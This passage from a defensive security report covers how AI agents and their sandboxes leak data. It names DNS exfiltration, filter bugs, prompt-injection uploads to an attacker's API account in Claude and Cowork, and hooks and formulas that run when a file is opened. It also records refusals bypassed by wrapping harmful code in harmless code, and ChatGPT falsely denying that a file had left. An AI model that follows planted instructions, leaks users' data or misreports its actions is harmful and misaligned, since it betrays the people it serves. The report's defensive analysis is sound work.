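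Most web traffic is encrypted, which limits what the proxy can check. A program that opens an encrypted connection normally sends the host name unencrypted, and the proxy uses that name to decide whether to allow the connection. It then passes on the encrypted data without reading it. The proxy can detect that a program is contacting github.com, but not which project it is accessing, whether it is downloading or uploading, or whose account it is using.

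The program also supplies the name, which may be false. Large hosting services serve many websites from the same machines. On some of these services, a program can send a permitted name without encryption and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that the standard proxy in Claude Code can't rule this out.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can check much more. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy as the destination. The proxy decrypts each request, inspects it, encrypts it again and forwards it. Docker's rules can then match the method, path and query of a web request, which lets an operator permit part of a service. This setup takes more work to maintain because some programs keep their own lists of trusted certificates and reject the proxy's. E2B names Node.js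 and a popular Python library as examples.

### Domain-name lookups that crossed the boundary

A sandbox can block every web connection and still leak data through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into numerical addresses. Before a program can connect to a host, it has to look up the address, and the lookup itself sends information:

1. The program asks a resolver, a server that handles lookups, for the address of a name.
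2. If the resolver doesn't already know the answer, it asks the server responsible for that domain.
3. The domain's owner controls that server and can log the full name, including any prefix.

If an attacker owns a domain, a program in the sandbox can leak a colleague's name by adding it to the front of the domain and doing a DNS lookup on the result. The resolver delivers the name to the attacker, so the program never has to connect to the attacker's server. Teams and Bing delivered data in a similar way when they fetched images for Copilot.

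Each part of a host name can hold up to 63 characters. BeyondTrust used up to 60 of them for data, with six bits per character, so one lookup carried up to 360 bits, or 45 bytes. A list of 40 colleagues at 15 bytes each takes 600 bytes, which fits in 14 lookups. The answers to lookups can also carry data, so an attacker can send commands into the sandbox.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet but not DNS lookups, which could carry data out. In the demonstration, a user opened a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor, uploaded a PDF of laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, which gave the attacker the valuable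 information without the whole file.

When a customised ChatGPT sends data to an outside service by the official route, the user sees the destination and the data and can refuse. The lookups bypassed that step, so no warning or approval prompt appeared. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. Check Point Research also used the channel to run commands in the sandbox. The commands and their results never passed through the model, so its refusals and the filters on its replies did not affect them. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem internally and completed its fix on 20 February 2026, before Check Point Research published in March.

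Amazon responded more slowly to the same fault. AgentCore's Code Interpreter has a Sandbox mode, which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, BeyondTrust told AWS that DNS lookups could still leave the sandbox. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, then withdrew it because of unspecified "other factors". On 23 December it said that it would change the documentation and not fix the behaviour. A week later it rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

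Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had separately reported the same flaw in November 2025 and worked out a likely cause. The sandbox was supposed to be offline, but it had to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, which programs find by looking up its name. AWS confirmed that it had left lookups on for this purpose. Finding S3 only requires resolving Amazon's names, but the sandbox resolved any name on the internet. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access".

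While the flaw was open, AWS recommended VPC mode, which runs the code in a private network that the customer configures, combined with a DNS firewall that refuses lookups of unlisted names. In tests on 26 April 2026, Gebala found that this combination works, but that VPC mode without the firewall still looks up outside names (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*).

| AgentCore mode | Looks up outside names | Opens outside connections |
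|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox | No | Only to S3 |
| VPC | Yes | No |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | No | No |

Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but Amazon's resolver still resolved outside domain names. Adding the firewall stopped this. Gebala tested whether names resolved and didn't set up a server to receive stolen data, but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had already shown that data can reach such a server through DNS lookups.

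If a sandbox has a route to the internet, its operator has to restrict both DNS lookups and connections. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, notes that a program can bypass a DNS firewall by skipping the lookup and connecting directly to an IP address.

Alternatively, the proxy can look up domain names so that the sandbox doesn't need a resolver. In E2B's sandboxes, filtering by domain automatically opens access to Google's public resolver at 8.8.8.8. Adding that address to the list of blocked destinations doesn't close it, so the customer has to specify an empty list of DNS servers. Permitted sites still work if the customer lists their names in a local file, each with any public IP address, because E2B's proxy reads the requested name and connects to the right host itself. A customer who lists three permitted domains would probably assume that nothing else is open and miss this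 setting.

An earlier version of this problem in Claude Code involved the gateway. Claude Code could run the network-testing commands ping, nslookup, dig and host without approval, and all four can look up a domain name. Rehberger reported this on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for them. Anthropic fixed the flaw by 6 June. Requiring approval works for a gateway that judges single commands, but not for a sandbox that runs arbitrary code, because any program there can look up a name without these commands.

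### Filters that did not enforce their lists

A correct allowlist can still leave the network open if the software applies it wrongly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such faults in Claude Code's network sandbox, which Anthropic released on 20 October 2025.

One flaw affected users who supplied an empty allowlist to block all network access. The software checked whether the list had any entries to decide both whether to start the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network. An empty list left nothing to filter, so the proxy wasn't needed, but the software also skipped the network restriction, and the sandbox could contact any server. Someone who tested the sandbox with one permitted domain would have seen it work correctly. Anthropic separated the two decisions in an update on 26 November.

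The other fault was that the filter and the operating system read the same host name differently. The filter checked whether the name ended with a permitted domain. The operating system, which made the connection, stopped reading at a null byte, a character that many programs treat as the end of a text. If a name contained a null byte, the filter could approve it for its ending while the operating system connected to the host named before the null byte. EchoLeak exploited a similar mismatch between Copilot's link filter and its renderer. The general fix is to reject any character that a valid host name can't contain, then connect using exactly the name that passed the check.

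Aonan Guan, who reported this fault on 3 April 2026, complained that Anthropic had fixed it without mentioning it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that its own team had found the problem first and released the fix on 31 March. For the empty-list fault, Anthropic published a vulnerability entry for the underlying software library but not for Claude Code. Guan objected that most users don't know the library exists, so a team that had relied on an empty list for five weeks would not have learned that its network had been open.

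If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting makes Claude Code refuse instead, as Mellafe Zuvic's gateway does when an error occurs. A company that relies on the sandbox for security should turn this setting on.

Tests run from inside a sandbox can wrongly indicate that traffic was blocked or that it got through. In BeyondTrust's first test of AgentCore, the command reported that it couldn't connect, but the lookup had already reached BeyondTrust's server. In E2B's sandboxes, a blocked connection can appear to succeed because the firewall accepts it before checking whether to forward anything. A tester therefore needs a server outside the sandbox that records what arrives.

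### Anthropic's own servers on the allowlist

A sandbox can leak data even if the proxy works, lookups are closed, and the allowlist contains only well-known companies. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* warns that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and Anthropic's own servers provided an example. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the Claude Code sandbox, was less careful and described even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated".

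In autumn 2025 Anthropic gave the code sandbox in its Claude assistant access to the network. By default the sandbox could reach only "package managers", through a short list of approved domains. Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, which developers' programs use to access Anthropic's models. The service also accepts file uploads. Each request includes an API key, a secret code that determines which account receives the file, and anyone with a developer account has one.

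Rehberger's attack began when the user asked Claude to analyse a document containing planted instructions. Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file in the sandbox, then ran a program that used Rehberger's key to upload the file to his account. One upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, over 600,000 times as much as a 45-byte lookup.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because a visible key looked suspicious. Rehberger got past the refusals by surrounding the harmful code with harmless code.

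Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic on 25 October, and the company closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. On 30 October it said this was a mistake and that such reports were in scope. Anthropic's documentation advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account, a fix that doesn't rely on anyone watching.

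Anthropic had not made that change when it released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor published a version of the attack that worked on Cowork. The victim gave Cowork a folder of property documents, then uploaded a Word file that posed as instructions for analysing them but contained hidden text in one-point white type. Without asking for approval, Cowork uploaded the largest document it could find to the attacker's account. The document was a loan estimate with financial details and parts of social security numbers.

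PromptArmor ran this demonstration with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way, so switching to a stronger model would not have reliably fixed the problem. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which its code runs.

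Anthropic later described the fix, a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts and decrypts all traffic to Anthropic's model service. The proxy passes on a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers (instructions sent along with a web request) that would make Anthropic's servers fetch another address, since those servers could otherwise relay data.

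Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because the servers can't make this distinction. An upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same to the servers as the attacker uploading a file from home. The request can be identified as coming from this user's session only inside the virtual machine. The drawback is that the proxy shares a machine with the code it restricts, so it has to withstand tampering by that code, which was Anderson's first requirement.

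### What an allowlist entry grants

After the Cowork case, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, its earlier view. An entry gives the sandbox every function the domain offers. When Anthropic allowed api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could use the model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

This makes the length of an allowlist a poor measure of how strict it is. The Trusted level in Anthropic's cloud environments permits about 200 entries, mostly sources of software. One of them, *.amazonaws.com, covers every Amazon address with that ending. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a storage area with such an address. The Trusted list also includes services such as Sentry and Datadog, which exist to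 receive error reports and logs from programs. A filter on domain names alone would not prevent a leak through these entries, but Anthropic's proxy also filters content, and nobody has demonstrated such a leak in the sources covered here.

Operators can assess an entry by asking four questions about the service:

- **Can an outsider hold an account there?** If so, the attacker may have somewhere to collect the data without owning a server.
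- **Does it accept uploads?** Forms, comments and log entries count as well as files. So does an ordinary page request if the service stores what it contains, as Google Forms does.
- **Does it redirect?** This matters most for a fetch tool that checks only the first address. In a sandbox, a program that follows a redirect opens a new connection, and the proxy checks that one too.
- **Does it fetch other addresses?** Here the service's own servers make the next request, outside the sandbox, and the operator's proxy has no chance to check it.

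The answers for three common entries show why a reputable owner is not enough.

| | npm (package registry) | GitHub (code host) | Anthropic's API (model provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads | Published packages | Code, snippets, comments | Files and prompts |
| Redirects | Not for ordinary downloads | Release downloads go to other GitHub hosts | Not in normal use |
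| Fetches other addresses | No | Yes, to import a project | Yes, for some requests |

A rule against services open to outsiders would block all three, and a programming agent could do little without them. The operator can still permit only the functions the agent needs.

**A package registry** distributes software that anyone can publish. An agent that installs packages needs to download them, but PromptArmor warns that an injected instruction could make it publish private data as a package. A decrypting proxy such as Docker's can allow downloads and block publishing because the two use different HTTP methods. Some information can still escape through downloads, since npm and Hugging Face publish download counts. If an attacker publishes 30 packages that nobody else uses, the agent can leak 30 bits by downloading some and not others, although automated downloads by mirrors and scanners would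 add noise to the counts.

A company can close both channels with a private copy of the registry that contains only approved packages. The operator could also install all the expected packages before the agent starts and then turn off the network, which works if the agent won't need any others. Users can't always remove the registry from the allowlist themselves. Anthropic's *network requirements* describes a sandbox whose allowlist groups domains by purpose, and members can turn off every group except package management.

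**A code host** is harder to restrict because the agent usually has to upload its work, which a download-only rule would block. Anthropic's separate proxy for GitHub checks where the work goes. The sandbox holds a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the user's real one outside the virtual machine. The agent can upload code only to the branch (a separate line of changes) it is working on, and requests to GitHub's programming interface reach only projects the user has attached to the session.

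This prevents the agent from posting data to a stranger's project, but it doesn't control who can read the user's own project. If the attached project is public, anything the agent uploads to its branch is public too. In the *DelegateGuard* tests, the remaining leaks happened through code review comments for the same reason. A company with private data in the sandbox should attach only private projects, or have someone review changes before the agent uploads them.

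For each **model provider** on the list, the operator needs the check that Anthropic added to Cowork, which ties every request to the user's own account. If the proxy doesn't check the account for one of the providers, an attacker can open an account there and have data uploaded to it. E2B can keep the user's stored key away from the code by inserting it into requests after they leave the sandbox. This stops an upload to the attacker's account only if the proxy also removes or replaces any other key the code supplies.

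Access to cloud storage needs a similar limit. In AgentCore's Sandbox mode, code can still reach S3, where an attacker can rent storage. Gebala points out that the code could send stolen data there if its AWS permissions allow it to write to the attacker's storage, though he didn't test the whole attack. Companies can prevent this by restricting those permissions to their own storage. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit granted read access to every S3 storage area, database table and stored secret in the customer's account. Removing permissions that the code doesn't need also limits what can leak through other channels.

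These controls take a lot of work, because someone has to understand each service well enough to separate its useful functions from its dangerous ones, and check again when the service changes. For Ines's calculation, the company can avoid that work by running the program without network access. The program can still add up the payments and save the result as a new spreadsheet, which Ines will open on her own laptop, outside the sandbox.

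## Generated files that act when opened or run

The sandbox keeps the assistant's program off the network, but it can't control what happens when the spreadsheet is opened elsewhere. Suppose the stranger's paragraph made the model add a formula that builds a web address on the stranger's server from the names in neighbouring cells. The formula does nothing in the sandbox, but when Ines opens the file on her laptop, her spreadsheet program can calculate the formula and request the address, which sends the names to the stranger's server.

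### Permission to write and what it leaves open

When a gateway lets an agent save a file, it approves only a change to a folder where the agent may work. The file's later effects depend on the program that opens or runs it, usually with the user's own authority. A rule such as "the agent may write anywhere in the project folder" limits where the agent can save files, but not what those files can do when opened or run.

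The programming agent Roo Code had this fault until version 3.22.6 fixed it in July 2025. According to GCVE (2025), if a user let the agent write files without asking for approval, an injected instruction could make it edit the settings of VS Code, the editor it worked in. One setting gives the location of the program that checks PHP code. The agent could replace that location with an attacker's command and then create a PHP file, and the editor would run the command even if the user had allowed the agent only to write files.

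Files differ in what sets them off.

| Trigger | File | Program that acts | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Web page | Browser | The reader's network access |
| Opening | Document with a remote image | Word processor | The reader's network access |
| Opening | Spreadsheet with formulas | Spreadsheet program | The reader's network access and the data in the sheet |
| Routine developer action | Version-control hook | Git | The developer's account |
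| Routine developer action | Build script | Build tool | The account that runs the build |
| Start-up | Project settings | Editor or programming agent | The developer's account |

A remote image in a document leaks data the same way as one in a chat pane. A spreadsheet formula can leak more because it recalculates, so if it refers to a whole column, it can also send names that Ines adds next week, which the assistant has never seen. Many office programs ask before they contact an outside address, or restrict files that came from the internet, so whether data leaks depends on the program, its settings and how the file arrived.

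The disclosed cases below involve programming agents, which write files that other programs routinely run. Git, which most developers use to record versions of their work, runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as when a developer commits (records a set of changes). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how an injected instruction could make the agent in Cursor, a code editor, write such a hook from inside its sandbox. Git would then run the hook outside the sandbox the next time something triggered it. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5.

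A build script can also give an agent access that the agent doesn't have itself. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a research project in which the compiler needs a file that the agent shouldn't see. If the agent can edit the build instructions, it can have the build print the file.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Editors and programming agents read settings from the project folder when they start, and some of these settings contain commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let such commands run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied someone else's repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contained a settings file with a hook for Claude Code. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking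 whether the developer trusted the folder. The command ran without the model's involvement, so there was no tool call for a gateway to check.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists one flaw of this kind, fixed in version 1.0.111, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that attackers could also use malicious project settings to steal the developer's key for Anthropic's models.

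The trust prompt covers the files in the folder when the user answers, but it does much less against files the agent writes later. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* describes a flaw in which Claude Code's sandbox didn't protect a settings file, settings.json, unless it existed when the session began. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which ran with the user's full permissions when Claude Code restarted. By then, the user would normally have trusted the folder. Anthropic patched this in version 2.1.2.

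The fix also has to cover other programs that the agent starts. *ParseGap* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex ran Git at start-up to check the state of the repository, and that Git then ran a program named in the repository's configuration. That program ran outside the sandbox and before the model's first turn, even though the folder was untrusted and read-only. OpenAI had not finished its repair when the paper appeared in November 2026.

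### A hook recommended by a web guide

Ines's colleague Tomas asks a programming agent to set up a repository for a budgeting tool. The agent reads a public guide, which recommends a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it records each commit. The guide's hook downloads a checking program and runs it on the changed files. The agent asks to write the hook, and the gateway has to decide whether to allow it.

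If the gateway allows the write, the hook will run the next time Tomas commits, using his account, keys and network connection. Many teams use such hooks to tidy code or catch passwords before they enter the repository, and a malicious guide would describe its hook the same way. Reading the script wouldn't show whether the hook is safe, because whoever publishes the checking program can change it before the hook downloads it.

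If the gateway refuses to write the file, it may block exactly what Tomas wanted. The guide is probably legitimate, and the file does nothing until he commits. A refusal also leaves the guide in the model's context, so the agent may put the same command in a build script, where no gateway rule forbids it.

It makes more sense to let the agent write the script in a form that can't run yet, or to hold the write, as *Kairos* does. The agent could save the script in a folder where Git doesn't look for hooks, while ordinary software records the guide's address beside it. Before anything activates the script, Tomas sees its text and source, and that it downloads a program. He can pin the checking program to one version, store a copy in the repository and run the hook in a sandbox without network access. Blocking the network has little effect on a formatting check, which needs only the project's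 files. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) likewise recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible.

A reviewer's approval should apply only to the exact text they have read. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) describes an early fault in his system for confining agents. An agent could ask to commit a corrected typo, wait for approval, add a backdoor to the pending changes and then commit both under that approval. Commey fixed this by making the approval lapse if the pending changes differ from those the reviewer saw.

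### Applications generated inside a chat

Chat assistants can also write small applications, such as a redundancy pay calculator, and run them beside the conversation. These are usually web pages with a script that starts as soon as the page appears. Each application needs one restriction to separate it from the chat and another to control its network access.

A product can separate the application from the chat by displaying it in a frame served from a different web address. The browser then stops the application's script from reading the chat or using the chat's login. This doesn't protect data inside the application, which may include figures of Ines's that the model wrote into it and others she types in. A content security policy can block every outside connection, but then a currency converter can't fetch today's rates.

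OpenAI says that applications made with ChatGPT's Canvas and Apps features run in a sandbox that can "detect unexpected communications and ask the user for their consent". The company doesn't define "unexpected" or report how often users agree, so it is hard to judge how well this protects them. As with Notion's prompt and encoded links, consent offers little protection unless the sandbox holds the request until the user answers and shows the data in readable form.

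The isolation ends if Ines downloads the calculator and opens it from her disk, because the chat's frame and policy no longer apply. The software that exports the file could insert a content security policy before everything the model wrote.

### Inert formats and labels

An inert file contains nothing for the program that opens it to execute. Plain text and a simple picture of a chart are nearly inert. CSV is a plain-text format for tables, but spreadsheet programs commonly treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. For Ines's file, software could keep formulas that use a short list of arithmetic functions and turn the rest into text, so she could still change a figure and see the total update. This check has to run on the finished file outside the sandbox, because the model's program controls everything inside. Inert formats suit documents, whose readers rarely need active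 content, but they can't be used for hooks and build scripts, which have to run to do their job.

A label can record that a file came from an untrusted source. Windows marks downloaded files, and Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted, read-only view until the user chooses to edit them. Cohen and colleagues, whose company sells software for tracking such files, want programming tools to distinguish files created by the user, the repository and the agent. The label helps only if the program that acts on the file checks it, and Git doesn't check who wrote a hook before running it. Windows may never mark a file that an agent writes directly into a shared folder, because the file wasn't downloaded. A single label per file also can't show that Tomas wrote twenty lines of a settings file and the agent added one.

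### Protected paths

Vendors can stop an agent from changing files that other programs are known to run. Codex keeps a project's .git, .agents and .codex folders read-only by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. According to a September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code never automatically approved writes to protected paths unless the user had made its bypass mode available. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* lists .pre-commit-config.yaml, a file commonly used to set up pre-commit hooks, among those paths. Tomas would therefore get a prompt if his agent tried to edit that file, unless he had turned prompts off.

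Protecting files and folders by name can leave gaps. OpenAI says .agents and .codex are read-only when they exist as folders, but doesn't say what happens if the agent creates them. The settings file that Claude Code left unprotected didn't exist yet. Git also accepts any folder with the right files as a repository, whatever its name, and Cohen and colleagues used this to get past Cursor's rule for .git. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

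Commey's system instead protects the files that make a folder executable, such as the HEAD file that every Git repository contains. He tested it with eight attacks that planted a file for another program to run later. His system blocked three and held the other five for a reviewer, while a list of permitted tools combined with an ordinary command sandbox stopped none. The tests didn't run an editor, so for editor tasks and agent hooks he counted an attack as successful once the file was in place.

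This protection made ordinary work harder. The system completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. One failed operation was creating a virtual environment (a folder with its own copy of Python), which is a normal step in setting up a project.

A vendor can also limit what a settings file can do. Lee and colleagues found an agent that stored its approval setting in the project folder, so an injected instruction could make the agent edit the setting and switch off all approvals. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the same fault in Microsoft's programming assistant. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now ignores a project settings file that would turn on its bypass mode. The user or an administrator has to turn on that mode somewhere else. This protection works even if an attacker can write to the file, but it covers only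 settings that the vendor has recognised as dangerous.

### Review before files leave the workspace

Ark, a research prototype described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), works on a temporary copy of the project and changes the copy only after the user approves each patch. If the user's own editor and Git never open such a copy, the agent's files can't trigger actions in either program before a review.

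Many products let the agent write directly to the user's folder. Docker's sandboxes do this by default, and changes appear there immediately. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to review the changes as they would an untrusted contributor's, before committing, building or opening the project in an editor. If the editor is already open, it may run a changed file before the user has reviewed it. In one of the Cursor cases, the agent altered the copy of Python in a virtual environment, and the editor's Python extension ran it while looking for installed versions. Cursor has fixed that flaw too.

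Reviewers may also not see everything an agent changes. Docker warns that hooks stored in .git don't appear in Git's usual list of changes. Having the agent work on a separate branch doesn't help, because it can still write to the whole repository. Commey cites a flaw that let six assistants write through a link in the project to a file in the user's home folder, while their approval prompts showed only the link's name.

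Setting up a project can change hundreds of files, and users already approve nearly all of the prompts they see. Software can reduce the work of reviewing these changes by separately listing the files that another program will run, along with the program and the trigger. Making that list for Tomas requires knowing every program on his laptop that reads the project folder, including each editor extension.

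## How designers list every output channel

Tomas needs a list of the programs that read one folder, while Ines's company needs a list of every path by which the assistant's output could cause an effect. Security engineers usually find such paths by diagramming the system and questioning each part, or by tracing data through the code. Both methods work best when an engineer can tell which inputs affect which outputs, which is rarely possible with a language model.

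### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows the processes that handle data, the stores that keep it, the outside parties that supply or receive it, and the flows between them. Analysts add trust boundaries, which are lines between zones with different privileges, such as a company's servers and the public internet. They then ask a fixed set of questions about the diagram. The best-known set is Microsoft's STRIDE, an acronym for six classes of threat.

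| Threat | Question | A possible answer for Ines's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as another source? | A stranger's sentence appears in the assistant's voice |
| Tampering | Can someone alter data? | A web comment changes a contact in memory |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny an action for lack of proof? | The log shows that Ines approved an email, but not who supplied its address |
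| Information disclosure | Can someone read what they shouldn't? | An image address contains names from the redundancy list |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system unusable? | A planted instruction keeps the agent fetching pages until its budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone gain authority they lack? | A file the agent wrote runs under Ines's account |

In an ordinary program, the analyst can rule out most combinations of input and output. For example, a function that formats dates can't put Ines's mail into its result. But a model can copy, translate or encode anything in its context into anything it writes, so the diagram must show a possible flow from every input to every output. Six inputs and ten outputs make 60 flows. Instead of examining each one, the analyst can label every input by whether it contains private data and whether an outsider can write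 to it. Once the context contains both private data and an outsider's text, any output might carry the data to the outsider.

The trust boundaries need to change too. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight boundaries, one of them around data logging. It treats flows across a boundary as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside one are secure. With an agent, that assumption can lead an analyst to miss an output channel. If Ines's company drew one boundary around the assistant, its log and the log viewer, the analyst would skip the path by which OpenAI's log viewer leaked a blocked reply. It is safer to draw a boundary around the model alone and treat everything it writes as untrusted.

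Threat-modeling methods adapted for AI can still miss threats from a system's output. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a company's working system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. They compared the threats they found with ten standard risk categories for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. They found data disclosure, poisoning and excessive resource use with all three methods, and prompt injection with two. With none of the methods did they find threats under improper output handling or excessive agency, the categories closest to the channels described here.

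The study covered only one system, and the researchers left a category empty when the match was unclear. The result doesn't show that the system had an output fault for the methods to miss. But the methods focused on attacks against data, models and inputs, so they would give an analyst little help in working out what happens when someone opens a report.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh class to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, and uses AI models to analyse a diagram automatically. This could save work, but the analysis is likely to miss an image request that the diagram leaves out.

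### Taint analysis and the model call

Taint analysis works on the code itself. An engineer specifies sources, where untrusted or secret data enters, and sinks, where data enters something that acts on it, such as a database or a browser. The software marks data at each source, follows it through the program, and reports any flow that reaches a sink without passing a recognised check. Marking untrusted data reveals where an attacker could cause an action, and marking secret data reveals leaks. Ines's image leak involves both kinds of data, because the stranger's paragraph and the spreadsheet both affect the image address.

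The trace breaks where the program calls the model, because no code describes how the model turns its input into output. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that two widely used tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark a model's reply as a source, so they lose any flow that passes through the model. Marking every reply as tainted keeps these flows but produces many false alarms.

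The PRISM method uses 25 labels, ranging from an exact copy to no trace, to describe how an input appears in the output. In 8,119 input-output pairs based on real Python programs, about 93% of inputs left some trace. To test PRISM on taint analysis, three reviewers examined 353 combinations of an input and a dangerous sink, and judged that an attacker's content could reach the sink in 110 of them.

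| Method | Reported flows that were real | Real flows found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every reply | 31% | 100% |
| Ask an AI model to judge the code | 58–70% | 39–68% |
| PRISM | 70–74% | 88–94% |

The ranges cover four AI models. PRISM first discards inputs that leave no trace, then has an AI model judge whether the output reaches the sink. The scores measure both steps together, but the second step probably accounts for most of the improvement because so few inputs leave no trace.

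Discarding inputs is risky when the aim is to list channels. The labels describe what happened in sample runs, and an attacker can write an input that the model won't ignore. The reviewers thought an attacker could reach the sink in four of 30 combinations whose input was labeled "ignored". PRISM also discards inputs that the model refused to act on, though a reworded request might succeed. A list of about twenty channels is short enough to assume that any input can reach any of them, even though false alarms are a serious burden in a large codebase.

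### Automatic scans of agent code

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which searches agents' source code for sensitive operations such as running commands, writing files and contacting servers. Cui ran it on 67 public projects, and in 50.8 minutes on a laptop it found 23,866 operations in 65 of them. It traced a possible source of the data for 41% of the operations and found a possible safeguard for 13%.

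The scan looks mainly at nearby code and can miss a safeguard elsewhere, so the share of operations that were unprotected may be lower than 87%. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards or limits on use kept the other 20 from counting as vulnerabilities. The scan found sources for 84% of file writes but was much less informative about operations where another program takes over, finding sources for only 11% of calls to external tools and 2% of browser operations.

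*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports that an earlier tool, LLMSmith, found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for building language-model applications. The paper observes that the model usually doesn't create the underlying fault, but lets an attacker reach a component that already acted on text too readily, such as a database, a template engine (which builds pages from text with embedded commands) or an XML parser.

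Scanners find only the kinds of sink they are configured to detect. *Agent Audit* (2026) treats model replies as sources, and its example sinks run code, commands or database queries. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that agents need a wider set, including code that writes memory, fetches URLs, loads skills or produces logs. Adding the chat pane's renderer to the list would cover Ines's image leak. A scan of her company's code would still miss Slack's preview program, because Slack runs it.

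### OWASP's guidance

The nonprofit OWASP (2026) publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, most recently on 3 August. One entry, improper output handling, covers output that an application passes on without adequate checks. The previous edition's entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, advised developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to other components. It also recommended encoding output for its destination, so that a browser displays markup as text and a database treats a value as data rather than as part of a command.

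These measures mainly stop output from running as code, so they can let through an image whose address contains private data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition explicitly covers displays that fetch outside resources automatically and terminals that act on control codes in text.

Improper output handling nevertheless fell from fifth place to tenth. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 incidents counted for the rest. Invicti says the category fell because other risks became more urgent. A data leak through a rendered image could also count as prompt injection or disclosure of sensitive information, so the lower rank is weak evidence that output faults are rare.

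Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) summarises two other entries, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (now ranked third). Under the disclosure entry, tool arguments, logs and telemetry (data that software reports about its own operation) count as outputs and need the same redaction as the reply. Under the agency entry, developers should give each tool only the functions and permissions it needs, and have ordinary code recheck privileged calls when they run.

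Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate list for agents that use tools, keep memory and cause later effects. It advises reading both lists, and Ines's assistant falls under both. The lists give types of fault, so her company still has to find where each could occur. Respan suggests writing down which feature exposes the application to each risk. If no feature is listed for a risk, the risk may be irrelevant or the company may have overlooked a feature.

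### The diagram and table for Ines's assistant

In the diagram for Ines's assistant, the model is in the centre, inside its own boundary. Six flows enter the model: Ines's messages, her mail, web pages, the spreadsheet, notes from memory, and results from tools and scripts. The mail, the spreadsheet and the notes contain private data. Outsiders can put text in the mail and web pages, and that text can reach the notes.

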